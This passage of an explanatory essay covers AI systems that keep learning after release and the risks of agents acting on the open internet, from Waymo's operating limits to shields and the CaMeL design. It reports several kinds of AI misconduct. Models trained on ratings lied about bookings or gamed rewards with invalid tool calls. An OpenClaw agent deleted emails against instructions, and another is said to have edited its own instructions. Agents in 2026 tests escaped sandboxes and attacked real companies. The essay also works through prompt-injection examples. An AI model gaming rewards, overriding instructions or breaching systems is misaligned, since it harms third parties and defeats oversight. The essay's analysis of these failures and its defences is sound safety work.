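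Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, so it looked safer than it was. Using another model to filter out conversations with harmful replies before training worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter was worse at recognising.

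These experiments show what training on ratings can produce, but not how often this happens in commercial products. The simulated ratings may be harsher or more lenient than real ones, and Williams and colleagues concede that one of their four settings, in which users followed the model's advice and rated it afterwards, was unrealistic. The behaviour appeared in models with up to 27 billion parameters, not only the smallest one. The 2% result matters most for real products because it requires only a few users to reward harmful replies.

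### Training coding models on live use

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its models on how programmers respond to the models' output. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain and two colleagues, 2025) describes a model that suggests the next edit as a programmer types and handles over 400 million requests a day. The programmer presses Tab to accept a suggestion.

In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

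0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's model does best by showing a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The training method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release a new version before each training step. One step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the second figure is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected far fewer.

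In March 2026 Cursor described the same approach for Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company turns users' reactions into rewards, retrains the model, checks it on a set of tests and can release a new version every five hours. In trials with users, 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in the code, and 3.13% fewer users sent a dissatisfied follow-up.

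Training also produced two behaviours that Cursor did not want. The first was that Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor originally discarded any example containing such a call and so never penalised it. Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and failure a reward of −1. A real attempt with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.6, so an invalid call, worth zero, scores better. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

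The second, subtler problem arose because part of the reward depended on the quality of the agent's edits, and Composer could not lose points for code it did not write. It began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never gave it a reason to stop, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Staff noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward. Tab also received zero reward for showing nothing, but Cursor wanted Tab to hold back.

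Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on live use gives a model more ways to exploit its reward, but they argue that exploits are also harder to hide than in a simulator, where cheating only shows up as a higher score. Real users want working code and react when they don't get it, so each exploit amounts to a bug report. This is plausible for code that fails visibly within the hour, but less so for a booking that the user wrongly believes has gone through, or for flattery that the user enjoys.

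How often a system is updated also affects the risk. OpenAI needed about two days after the full release to conclude that GPT-4o had a problem. With a release every five hours, Composer could go through nine or ten versions in that time, and a fault could grow over several of them before anyone recognised it. Frequent releases would also let Cursor correct a fault within hours.

### Errors that only users reveal

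Feedback from use can also expose errors that no test set contains. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue that systems that still receive a usable measure of success after release should never stop learning, because the world changes, goals change, new situations arise, and the system's own actions alter what it meets next. They do not accept that freezing a system is safer, since a frozen system gets worse until people notice and retrain it. They exempt cases such as a program that has provably solved checkers, a closed environment.

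Along with Cursor's suggestions, a commercial example comes from the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 introduced a system that matched drivers with riders and kept learning from the results. Every match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible next. Lyft switched back and forth between matching policies to measure the effect before adopting the new one everywhere. Behdin and colleagues report that drivers completed millions more rides a year and that annual revenue rose by over $30 million.

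The results from Lyft and Cursor support learning from use, but they compare a new system with an old one. They don't show that the system had to learn continuously, or that retraining it less often on the same feedback would have worked less well. BlenderBot 3x also improved with the help of public ratings, although it learned only between releases.

Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to trustworthy feedback and give click-through rates as an example. But on Hardt's video site, clicks partly reflect where the site placed each video. A completed ride or an edit that stays in the code is better evidence because it depends less on whether the system persuaded someone.

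The GPT-4o episode supports both sides. The faulty version got better ratings in the trial, but wider use revealed within days what OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI concluded that evaluations will never catch everything. But its staff found the fault by interpreting what users did and wrote, and then decided to withdraw the update. When ratings serve directly as a reward, nobody makes that judgement before the next version learns from them.

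## Agents that act and keep memories on the open internet

An agent that keeps notes can change through use without being retrained, since something it reads on Monday can alter what it does on Thursday. Tools and web access also open its environment to outsiders. Everything the agent reads is an input, including pages and emails from people who have no dealings with its owner. Its actions also affect people who never agreed to deal with it, such as those who receive its messages or run the servers it contacts.

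A chatbot that picks up a false claim may repeat it to a user, who can disregard it, but an agent may act on the claim by paying a bill or deleting a file before anyone sees the mistake. Lorica (2026), in *The model may not be your biggest risk*, argues that a weaker model that can change many files and records may be more dangerous than a more capable one that is tightly restricted. In his view, the risk depends on how much damage the system can do before someone stops it.

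### How text becomes an instruction

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text. Developers mark which text comes from the user and which from a web page, and they train the model to obey only the user's text. But the model learns this distinction from examples and may get it wrong. In prompt injection, someone places text in material the model will read so that the model treats it as an instruction. An agent asked to summarise a page may then follow instructions that the page's author put there.

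Prompt injection works immediately, even on a frozen model, whereas data poisoning, which also relies on planted text, works only after developers train on that text.

Suppose an agent reads 200 pages a day, one page in 10,000 contains an injected instruction, and the agent follows one in ten of these instructions. Its owner can expect an incident about once every 500 days and may never see one in testing. Across 100,000 such agents, there would be about 200 incidents a day. Attackers can also increase the share of pages that contain injected instructions at any time by publishing more of them.

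### Notes as a form of learning

Write θ for the model's parameters, xₜ for what the agent reads at step t, and mₜ for its stored notes. Its action aₜ and its next set of notes are then

aₜ = f(xₜ, mₜ; θ)

mₜ₊₁ = g(mₜ, xₜ, aₜ; θ)

A frozen model's weights θ never change, but the agent still learns in the sense that the same input can lead to a different action once its notes m have changed. Testers usually evaluate the agent before release with empty notes or notes they wrote themselves, and the results become less informative as real notes accumulate.

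Learning from notes is faster than learning through training. Souly and colleagues needed about 250 documents to plant a backdoor, and Cursor needs hours to release a retrained model, but a single note can change an agent's next action. Notes are also easier to correct, because a person can read them and delete a line or restore an earlier copy, but this helps only if someone checks them.

Notes also make the effects of prompt injection last longer. In the example above, about 0.2% of agents follow an injected instruction on any given day. If each incident also leaves a harmful note that nobody removes, about 52% of the agents will have at least one such note after a year.

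OpenClaw, released in January 2026, is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. It can use its owner's email, files and payment services. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) reports over 220,000 installed copies and describes the agent as continuously learning through stored memories, settings that define its identity and behaviour, and a library of skills.

Most of this is plain text. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, the software inserts instruction files into the model's prompt at the start of each turn, and the agent can edit all of them. One of them, SOUL.md, describes the agent's character and how it should behave. In *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, published on the AI platform Hugging Face, a user reports that OpenClaw updates its seven files by itself. The file about the user contained a "strategic decision filter" that the user had never dictated.

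### The deleted inbox

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) discuss two OpenClaw cases in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. They are mainly concerned with systems that keep generating novelty, and they treat OpenClaw as an early step toward such systems. The evidence for the two cases is very different.

The first comes from posts on X on 23 February 2026 by Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails* reproduces part of them. Yue had asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to, but it started deleting emails. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

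Later accounts disagree about the damage. ForkLog reports that the agent indiscriminately cleared the inbox, while the AI Incident Database describes only an attempt to delete emails. TechBriefly (2026) gives the most specific figure, more than 200 emails.

According to Yue, the agent lost her instruction during context compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long task fills that space, the software replaces earlier text with a summary. If the summary leaves out a restriction, the model no longer receives it. Even a fairly reliable summariser will eventually leave one out. If each compaction has a 95% chance of keeping a given instruction, the chance that it survives 14 compactions is just under half.

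The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox before Yue connected it to her larger real one. The test inbox was presumably too small to trigger the compaction that caused the failure. If so, no number of trials on it would have revealed the problem. The attempt to stop the agent by phone probably failed because a stop message is more text for the model to interpret, whereas ending the program on the computer doesn't depend on the model.

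### The agent that edited its own instructions

In the second case, Sheth and colleagues report that an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own SOUL.md file, and that its owner noticed the change in behaviour only two weeks later. They cite a guide to agent permissions from the site CrewClaw. No earlier report is known, so the case remains unverified.

It is at least technically possible for a nightly job to rewrite an agent's text files with new lessons. *Self-Improving Agent v3*, offered on the OpenClaw add-on site ClawHub, includes such a job. ClawHub flags the add-on as suspicious, and its page showed only 111 downloads. A user who installs it has chosen this behaviour, whereas the agent in the CrewClaw story supposedly set up the job unprompted.

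A better-documented case involves an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun, which publicly attacked a software engineer, Scott Shambaugh. In *When Given Ultimate Power, Does AI Become Evil?*, Bersin presumes the reason was that Shambaugh had not accepted the agent's code for an open-source project. In a statement quoted on the discussion site Hacker News, the agent's operator could not say when some lines in its instruction files had appeared or changed, but assumed the files had drifted after the agent joined a social network for agents. One commenter thought this sounded like an excuse. Without dated copies of every version of the files, outsiders can't tell whether the operator or the agent wrote those lines, and the operator may not know either.

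Sheth and colleagues describe the general problem formally. Let h(A) be the harm done by an output A, and let Mₜ stand for what an overseer has learned by time t. The estimated risk is

Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ]

and the overseer accepts an output if this is at most some threshold ε. Approval fails over time when an earlier output stays within ε but a later one exceeds it. For an agent that can edit its own instructions, an approval therefore covers only the instructions as they stood on the day of the review.

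### A social network for agents

MJ Rathbun joined Moltbook, a network where agents post, comment and vote. Moltbook attracted a lot of attention in late January 2026, and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, marvelled that the agents seemed to be organising themselves.

The cloud security company Wiz reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that Moltbook's database was open to anyone on the internet. The database listed 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Moltbook didn't limit how many agents a person could register, and it had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. Wiz concluded that the network was largely humans operating fleets of bots. *Agents of Chaos* reports that registrations later reached 2.6 million.

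These figures limit what anyone can learn from Moltbook about how agents behave. Sheth and colleagues cite research that found that agents' behaviour there drifted over time and responded to incentives. But some of the posts may have come from people, and 88 agents with one owner may share a model and similar instructions, in which case they don't provide 88 independent observations.

Agents that read the site were at risk no matter who wrote the posts. The developer Simon Willison pointed out that Moltbook's standard installation told each agent to fetch instructions from the site at intervals of at least four hours and follow them. Whoever controlled the site could therefore instruct all of these agents. Wiz also found that outsiders could edit any existing post, so a post could change after an owner had checked it. Moltbook fixed the security flaws within hours of Wiz's first report.

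A separate risk assessment counted 506 attempted prompt injections on Moltbook in 72 hours, including 60 copies of one post by a single account. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites this count as evidence that such attacks already exist in public data. The count doesn't show how many agents obeyed.

### Who can still intervene

An owner whose agent read a harmful post on Moltbook could switch off the agent, but could not remove the post or warn the other owners. Reid and colleagues, at Australia's Gradient Institute, classify deployments by how much of such a response an organisation can carry out itself. They define three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

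| Tier | Basis of trust | What the deploying organisation controls | What it depends on others for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent | It knows where each agent comes from | All agents and their permissions, the format of their messages, logs, tests and rollback | Nothing within the system, although a supplier may operate some controls for it |
| Federated governance: several organisations accept common rules | The agreement or platform vouches for members | Its own agents' permissions, input filters and approval steps | Shared message formats, identity checks, records of conduct, joint tests, limits on shared resources |
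| Open environments: no central authority | Verified case by case, or absent | Whom its agents deal with and at what stakes, plus hard limits on what they do | Identities for all agents, monitoring of the whole population, emergency stops across platforms |

An agent might order 1,000 units instead of 100 by mistake. If the order went to another department of the same company, staff can cancel it. If it went to a member of a shared marketplace, canceling it depends on the marketplace's rules and on people who work much more slowly than the agents. If it went to an unknown agent on the open internet, the company may not be able to find out who is responsible for that agent, let alone recover the money.

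Many controls do not yet exist in the third tier, whereas in the first two someone at least has the authority to operate each control. Reid and colleagues report that technical standards for verifying an agent's identity are mature, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. No single operator can stop a failure that spreads across several platforms, and it is unclear who would be legally liable for the interruption if one tried.

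Reid and colleagues state that an organisation enters a tier by choosing to operate there. But they warn that a service built for human customers becomes a different system when a customer sends an agent instead. The organisation may not have chosen this or be able to detect it. It can therefore move into a more open tier without changing anything.

The tiers are based on who governs the agents, which is only part of an environment's openness. Yue's case involved one agent with one owner, and Reid and colleagues leave failures of that kind to other guides. A company that governs all its agents is still exposed to open inputs if one of them reads the web.

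Evidence about the third tier is also thin. Reid and colleagues found that companies in mid-2026 mostly used agents internally or gave customer-facing ones narrow tasks. They describe several of the failures in this tier as theoretically grounded but not yet seen at scale. They can measure one change, in the tools that agents use. The UK AI Security Institute found signs of AI authorship in 6% of tools on one type of server in early 2025 and in 62% a year later. Agents increasingly act in surroundings that other agents have written, which creates a feedback loop that no single developer controls.

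### Tests that were not closed

Before releasing a model, AI companies test it for dangerous abilities in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it. In cybersecurity tests, they often switch off the model's safeguards to see what it can do without them. This is reasonable if the sandbox is closed, but if it isn't, a model with orders to attack and no safeguards can reach real systems.

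In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Lorica attributes the incident to decisions about the test's design, since OpenAI had switched off the safety filters and the network isolation was weaker than the test's designers had assumed.

The agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 of them had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test was scored. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. *OpenAI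 to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI later paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks.

Anthropic then searched its own records. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, and in August it found a fourth, from January. All four occurred in exercises built by the same outside partner. In each, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Its instructions did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack.

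| Model | Runs | Effect outside the test | How the model's written reasoning treated the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | As simulated, despite strong evidence that it was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records | As a real company that was part of the exercise |
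| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped | As part of a replica of the internet, until late in the run |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model might have had internet access. The search missed the fourth incident because the automated agent used to find relevant transcripts overlooked some. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic has not yet assessed another incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Mythos 5.

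In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation in their reasoning. It has since withdrawn that explanation. Its researchers restarted the models from points in the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. Stronger hints that the surroundings were real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model had stopped by itself in the original run but continued in most of the reruns.

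Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing a task. It still believes that none of them would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. These explanations are compatible, because the models needed the open connection to do the harm and their behaviour made that harm likely. Anthropic also considers similar behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are on.

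Since then, Anthropic has hardened its test environments, extended its monitoring and set conditions for partners that run unreleased models without safeguards. METR is investigating independently, initially for eight weeks. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a misconfigured exercise that can't be solved within its permitted scope, a kind of case Anthropic had not tested before.

In a replica of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying these rates to the real internet, where it can't safely repeat the test.

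## Limiting what a system may receive and do

Designers can restrict how much of an open environment reaches a system and what the system can do in response, even though they can't list everything the environment may contain. Limits on actions have an advantage over testing because they hold for every input, including those nobody foresaw. If a shop's till rejects any price below cost, the agent that runs the shop can't sell at a loss, whatever its customers write. But limits can fail, as they did in the 2026 test incidents, when models got out through boundaries that were weaker than the testers believed.

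### Writing down where a system may operate

A driverless car's operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as places, roads and weather, in which it may drive itself. A car at Level 4 of SAE International's scale for automated driving does all the driving, but only in restricted areas or conditions, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by America's National Transportation Safety Board. If something fails, the car should stop safely by itself, so nobody has to take over.

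A simplified domain for an imaginary robotaxi might look like this.

| Condition | Written limit | How the system checks it | Response at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Streets in the mapped district | Position on the map | Plan no route beyond the edge |
| Road type | No freeways | Map | Plan no route that uses one |
| Weather | No flood warning in force | Forecasts | Accept no new trips, finish or park |
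| Road surface | No standing water of unknown depth | The car's own perception | Stop before the water and turn back |
| Vehicle | All sensors working | Self-test | Pull over and call for help |

Ordinary software can check the first three conditions reliably. But to check the road surface, the car has to recognise water, using the same learned perception whose mistakes the domain is meant to guard against. If the car doesn't notice that it has left its domain, it will keep driving as if it were still inside.

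A system must also respond safely to the hazards it detects. In spring 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 robotaxis after one drove into a flooded, impassable road in San Antonio, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). The road safety regulator NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads, a car might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it may have been unable to cross.

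Waymo had no permanent fix ready, so it narrowed the domain. By 20 April it had tightened the fleet's weather limits and updated its maps, according to NHTSA. It also restricted freeway driving, which NHTSA records as an interim measure while Waymo worked on software to detect construction zones. A written domain lets a company withdraw its cars from the conditions in which they fail before it knows how to correct the fault.

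This remedy works only for faults tied to a condition someone can exclude. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that in November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo can prevent the first fault by keeping its cars off freeways, but it can't exclude the second in the same way because a police officer may direct traffic on any street.

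### What Waymo's safety figures measure

By July 2026 Waymo was offering rides to the public in more than ten cities, within set service areas such as 50 square miles of Nashville. Its latest safety figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. The rates below, reported by Waymo, are crashes per million miles.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
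|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Over that distance, the rate in the first row would mean about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 at the human rate. For serious crashes, the numbers are roughly 3 and 58.

Waymo counts crashes it had to report to NHTSA, whoever was at fault. The human rates come from police reports and mileage estimates for the same counties, on the same types of road, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ between neighbourhoods.

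About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo also raises the human injury rate to compensate. If that means dividing by 0.68, the human rate without the adjustment would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. Waymo does not correct for the time of day, though human crash rates are generally higher late at night, and neither side's data include much snow. The method is based on Waymo's own research, but that research has been peer reviewed, and outsiders can download the data.

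These figures are strong evidence that the cars crash less often than human drivers inside their domain. They are much weaker evidence about other roads, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The figures also leave out dangerous or disruptive behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. Inside the permitted area, for example, Waymo's cars have blocked junctions and passed stopped school buses.

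### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

The designers had foreseen dark traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had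 worked in smaller power cuts.

Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive five. If a power cut raises incoming requests to 30 a minute, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 requests are waiting and a new one takes ten minutes to reach the front, a delay that would not appear in a test with one car at one dark junction.

So each car may have been within its domain while the fleet as a whole was in a situation its designers hadn't prepared for. Stopping and waiting, the usual response to trouble, is a nuisance when one car does it but can block a district when many do. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the operator treats each car as independent.

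Waymo eventually suspended the service in the area, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It has since said it will give the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This removes some of the requests but also some human checks, and Waymo does not say in its account how it weighed the two.

### Stopped school buses

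Texas drivers must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car passed a stopped bus with its stop arm out. The fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, and the regulator thought it likely that similar incidents had happened before.

The school district in Austin had documented 19 cases of Waymo robotaxis improperly passing school buses. It asked Waymo to stop operating while students board and leave buses, which would have narrowed the operating domain by a few hours a day. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had complied or planned to. A district spokesperson said that Waymo had refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

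Waymo relied instead on a software update, then formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped, or began to stop, for a bus and then moved on before the bus had turned off its lights or withdrawn its stop arm.

On 12 January 2026, after the update, an empty Waymo car came upon a bus picking up students in Austin and was the first vehicle to stop. It prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the assistant answered "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB counted six vehicles that passed the bus, most of them driven by people, and nobody was hurt.

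The car stopped and sought help, as a cautious design requires. Human confirmation was too slow during the power cut, and in this case it was wrong. Handing a doubtful case to a person reduces risk only if that person answers correctly and in time, so designers need to test the human response as well.

Waymo says that it handles thousands of encounters with school buses every week, and handles them better than human drivers, who had committed over 10,000 school bus violations a year in the Austin district. Human drivers also meet far more buses, so a fair comparison would use violations per encounter, just as the crash comparison uses miles. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry to determine whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo declared it complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, as reported in The Straits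 Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

### Shields for learned controllers

A rule such as "stay stopped while the bus's arm is out" applies to actions, not places. Designers can enforce such rules with a shield, a separate check that blocks or replaces any action by a learned system that would break a stated safety rule. *Follow the STARs* (2025) notes that a shield treats the learned system as a black box, so engineers can add one without understanding or retraining the system.

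Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, showed how to compute a shield from a safety rule and a rough model of how the surroundings can respond. The method treats the surroundings as an opponent that may make any move the model allows. It looks for the states from which the system can keep the rule forever, whatever the opponent does:

W₀ = all states that do not break the rule

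Wₖ₊₁ = the states in Wₖ with at least one action after which every possible next state is also in Wₖ

The computation stops when a round removes nothing. In use, the shield allows any action that is certain to lead to a remaining state and blocks all others.

Suppose a warehouse robot moves on this grid. At each step it can move one cell in any of the four directions or stay put, but the belt carries it one cell to the right whatever it tries to do. It must never fall down the shaft.

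| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | floor | floor | floor | floor | floor |
| **B** | floor | floor | belt | belt | shaft |

The starting set leaves out B5, the shaft. The first round removes B4, because every action there ends in the shaft. The second removes B3, because every action there leads to B4. The third removes nothing, since the robot can stay put in any of the other seven cells. The shield therefore blocks a move right from B2 and a move down from A3, A4 or A5, and allows every other action. A simpler check that blocked only moves into the shaft would let the robot step onto the belt, where every action eventually leads to the shaft.

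Suppose workers extend the belt to B2 and nobody updates the model. The shield still classifies B2 as safe and lets the robot enter. The robot then has no safe action, and the belt carries it through B3 and B4 and down the shaft.

The shield in one of the researchers' own examples can fail in the same way. A tank holds 100 litres, and its inlet valve must stay open for at least three seconds at a time, letting in up to two litres a second. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, since six more litres could fill the tank. If the valve wears and lets in three litres a second, opening it at 93 litres can bring the total to 102. In the mathematics of Alshiekh and colleagues' method, any state in which the surroundings have departed from the model counts as a win for the shield, so the shield only has to work where the model holds.

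Designers can guard against surprises by including more possibilities in the model. If they include the possibility that B2 has a belt, the robot has one fewer cell it can use. But if a belt could appear in any cell and run in any direction, no cell is safe, and no shield exists. To build a shield for an open environment, designers must therefore assume that some things won't happen, and they have to justify those assumptions separately.

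Shields work well when the model they rely on is accurate. In a simulation of a car learning to drive around a block, the unshielded learner was still hitting walls at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that a shield that replaces actions must stay on after training, because the learner may never have learned to avoid the actions the shield kept correcting.

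### Limits on language-model agents

Most language-model agents can't have a full shield because nobody can write a usable model of everything that might follow from sending an email or running a command on the internet. Their developers can still limit the available actions more crudely. Reid and colleagues recommend choosing tools so that an organisation's agents can't cause serious harm even by combining all their permitted actions. For example, an agent that can read private files can't leak them unless it can also send information out, such as by messaging any address.

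Limits on what a system may do have to be enforced outside the model. Summer Yue's agent began deleting emails after it lost her instruction to wait. If the email account had let the agent label messages but not delete them, losing the instruction would have done little harm.

A network allowlist lists the addresses an agent's software may contact and blocks all others. Listing forbidden addresses instead works badly on the open internet, because an attacker can set up a new address in minutes. But an allowlist that includes a site where anyone can publish still exposes the agent to planted text, and may give it somewhere to post private data.

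Developers can also fix the format of an agent's output. Suppose a refund agent may return only an order number, a decision to approve, refuse or escalate, and an amount. Ordinary software rejects anything else, along with any refund above $50 or above the price paid. A persuasive customer may still get an undeserved refund, but can't get a discount code or a change of price. If the software also stops refunds once they total $2,000 in a day, the company can't lose more than that through refunds each day, even if thousands of people attack the agent together. Reid and colleagues compare such caps to the circuit breakers of financial markets, and caution that choosing the thresholds is not trivial.

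A cap of this kind doesn't require the agent to recognise an attacker, which agents do poorly. Reid and colleagues cite a benchmark based on Werewolf, a party game in which players try to identify a hidden adversary. Agents in the deceiving role won 70% of the games, whereas each side wins about half when competent humans play.

These limits need their own tests. Reid and colleagues suggest that testers act as the model and try to break out of its restrictions. Testers can then see what a misbehaving model could do before any model misbehaves.

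### Keeping instructions apart from data

To counter prompt injection, Reid and colleagues advise treating whatever a remote tool returns as untrusted, and removing or isolating anything in it that looks like an instruction. But a filter can only catch instructions it detects, and an attacker can keep rewording an instruction until the filter misses it.

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, avoids this problem by dividing the work between two models. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay her plumber's latest invoice. The first model receives only her request and writes a short program that finds the plumber's last email, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes the payment. The second model reads the email and supplies those two values, but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks every use of a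 tool against security rules.

An instruction hidden in the email, such as one to forward the user's inbox to a stranger, can't add a step to the program. It can still corrupt a value the program uses, for example by supplying the attacker's account number, so the rules have to cover such values too. One rule might require the user's approval before the agent pays any account whose number came from an email.

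The separation makes some tasks harder or impossible. Because the first model plans without reading the data, it can't properly handle a request such as "do whatever my manager's email asks", where the steps come from the email. The approval rules also interrupt the user, who may start approving requests without reading them if there are too many.

### What a narrow scope costs

Reid and colleagues present "lock down the operating scope" as one of two ways for an organisation to run agents among unknown parties on the open internet. They acknowledge that a locked-down agent has less freedom to act and is far less general-purpose than today's assistants. They think the approach suits straightforward tasks that need more flexibility than conventional software offers, such as helping customers choose from a catalogue or turning insurance documents into structured data.

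The alternative to deploying a narrow agent is to keep a general-purpose one and join voluntary schemes that verify identities and record reputations. These schemes are still largely immature, so a general-purpose agent deployed now often has little protection.

Users face the same choice, and some may pick a riskier system over the narrow one. Reid and colleagues report that OpenClaw quickly became the fastest-growing project on the code-sharing site GitHub. This shows demand for agents with few limits, but it doesn't show that OpenClaw's users had given up safer ones. Microsoft has since built a product called Scout on the same technology and marketed it with security and administrative controls, so there appears to be demand for restricted versions too.

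A strict limit can increase harm overall if it drives enough users to a less restricted system. Suppose a strictly limited agent causes one incident per 10,000 tasks, a moderately limited one causes five, and an unrestricted one causes 20. If everyone would accept the moderate version, but a share q of users would abandon the strict version for the unrestricted one, the strict version leads to 1 + 19q incidents per 10,000 tasks. That is worse than five once q exceeds about 21%. This is a serious concern when the alternative is much more dangerous and easy to obtain. It is less of a concern for a bank's refund agent, because customers can't have their own unrestricted agent approve the refunds.

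The alternative to a Waymo car is usually a human driver. At the company's reported rates for Austin, moving a million miles of travel from its cars to average human drivers would add about 2.7 injury crashes. This is the best argument for Waymo's refusal to suspend service during school-bus hours, although ride-hailing drivers may be safer or less safe than average, and Waymo says it lacks public data to compare them. But the district asked for a halt of a few hours a day because of a known fault that endangered children, and nobody had yet shown that the update worked. Waymo accepted restrictions for floods and freeways in similar circumstances. A temporary halt with a review date would have been reasonable here too.

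A company can also widen a narrow domain in steps. Waymo opened its Houston service in February 2026 to people on an interest list, and carried more than 100,000 of them before it opened the service to everyone in August. In Dallas, it planned to run driverless tests on freeways before taking the public on them. Each extension adds conditions that the earlier record doesn't cover, so the company has to be ready to narrow the domain again.

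## Controlling when learning takes effect

Designers can also choose how long to hold new data before it can change a system's behaviour. A long delay gives people time to find bad data and faulty versions of the system, but it leaves the system acting on old information while its surroundings change.

### Four arrangements

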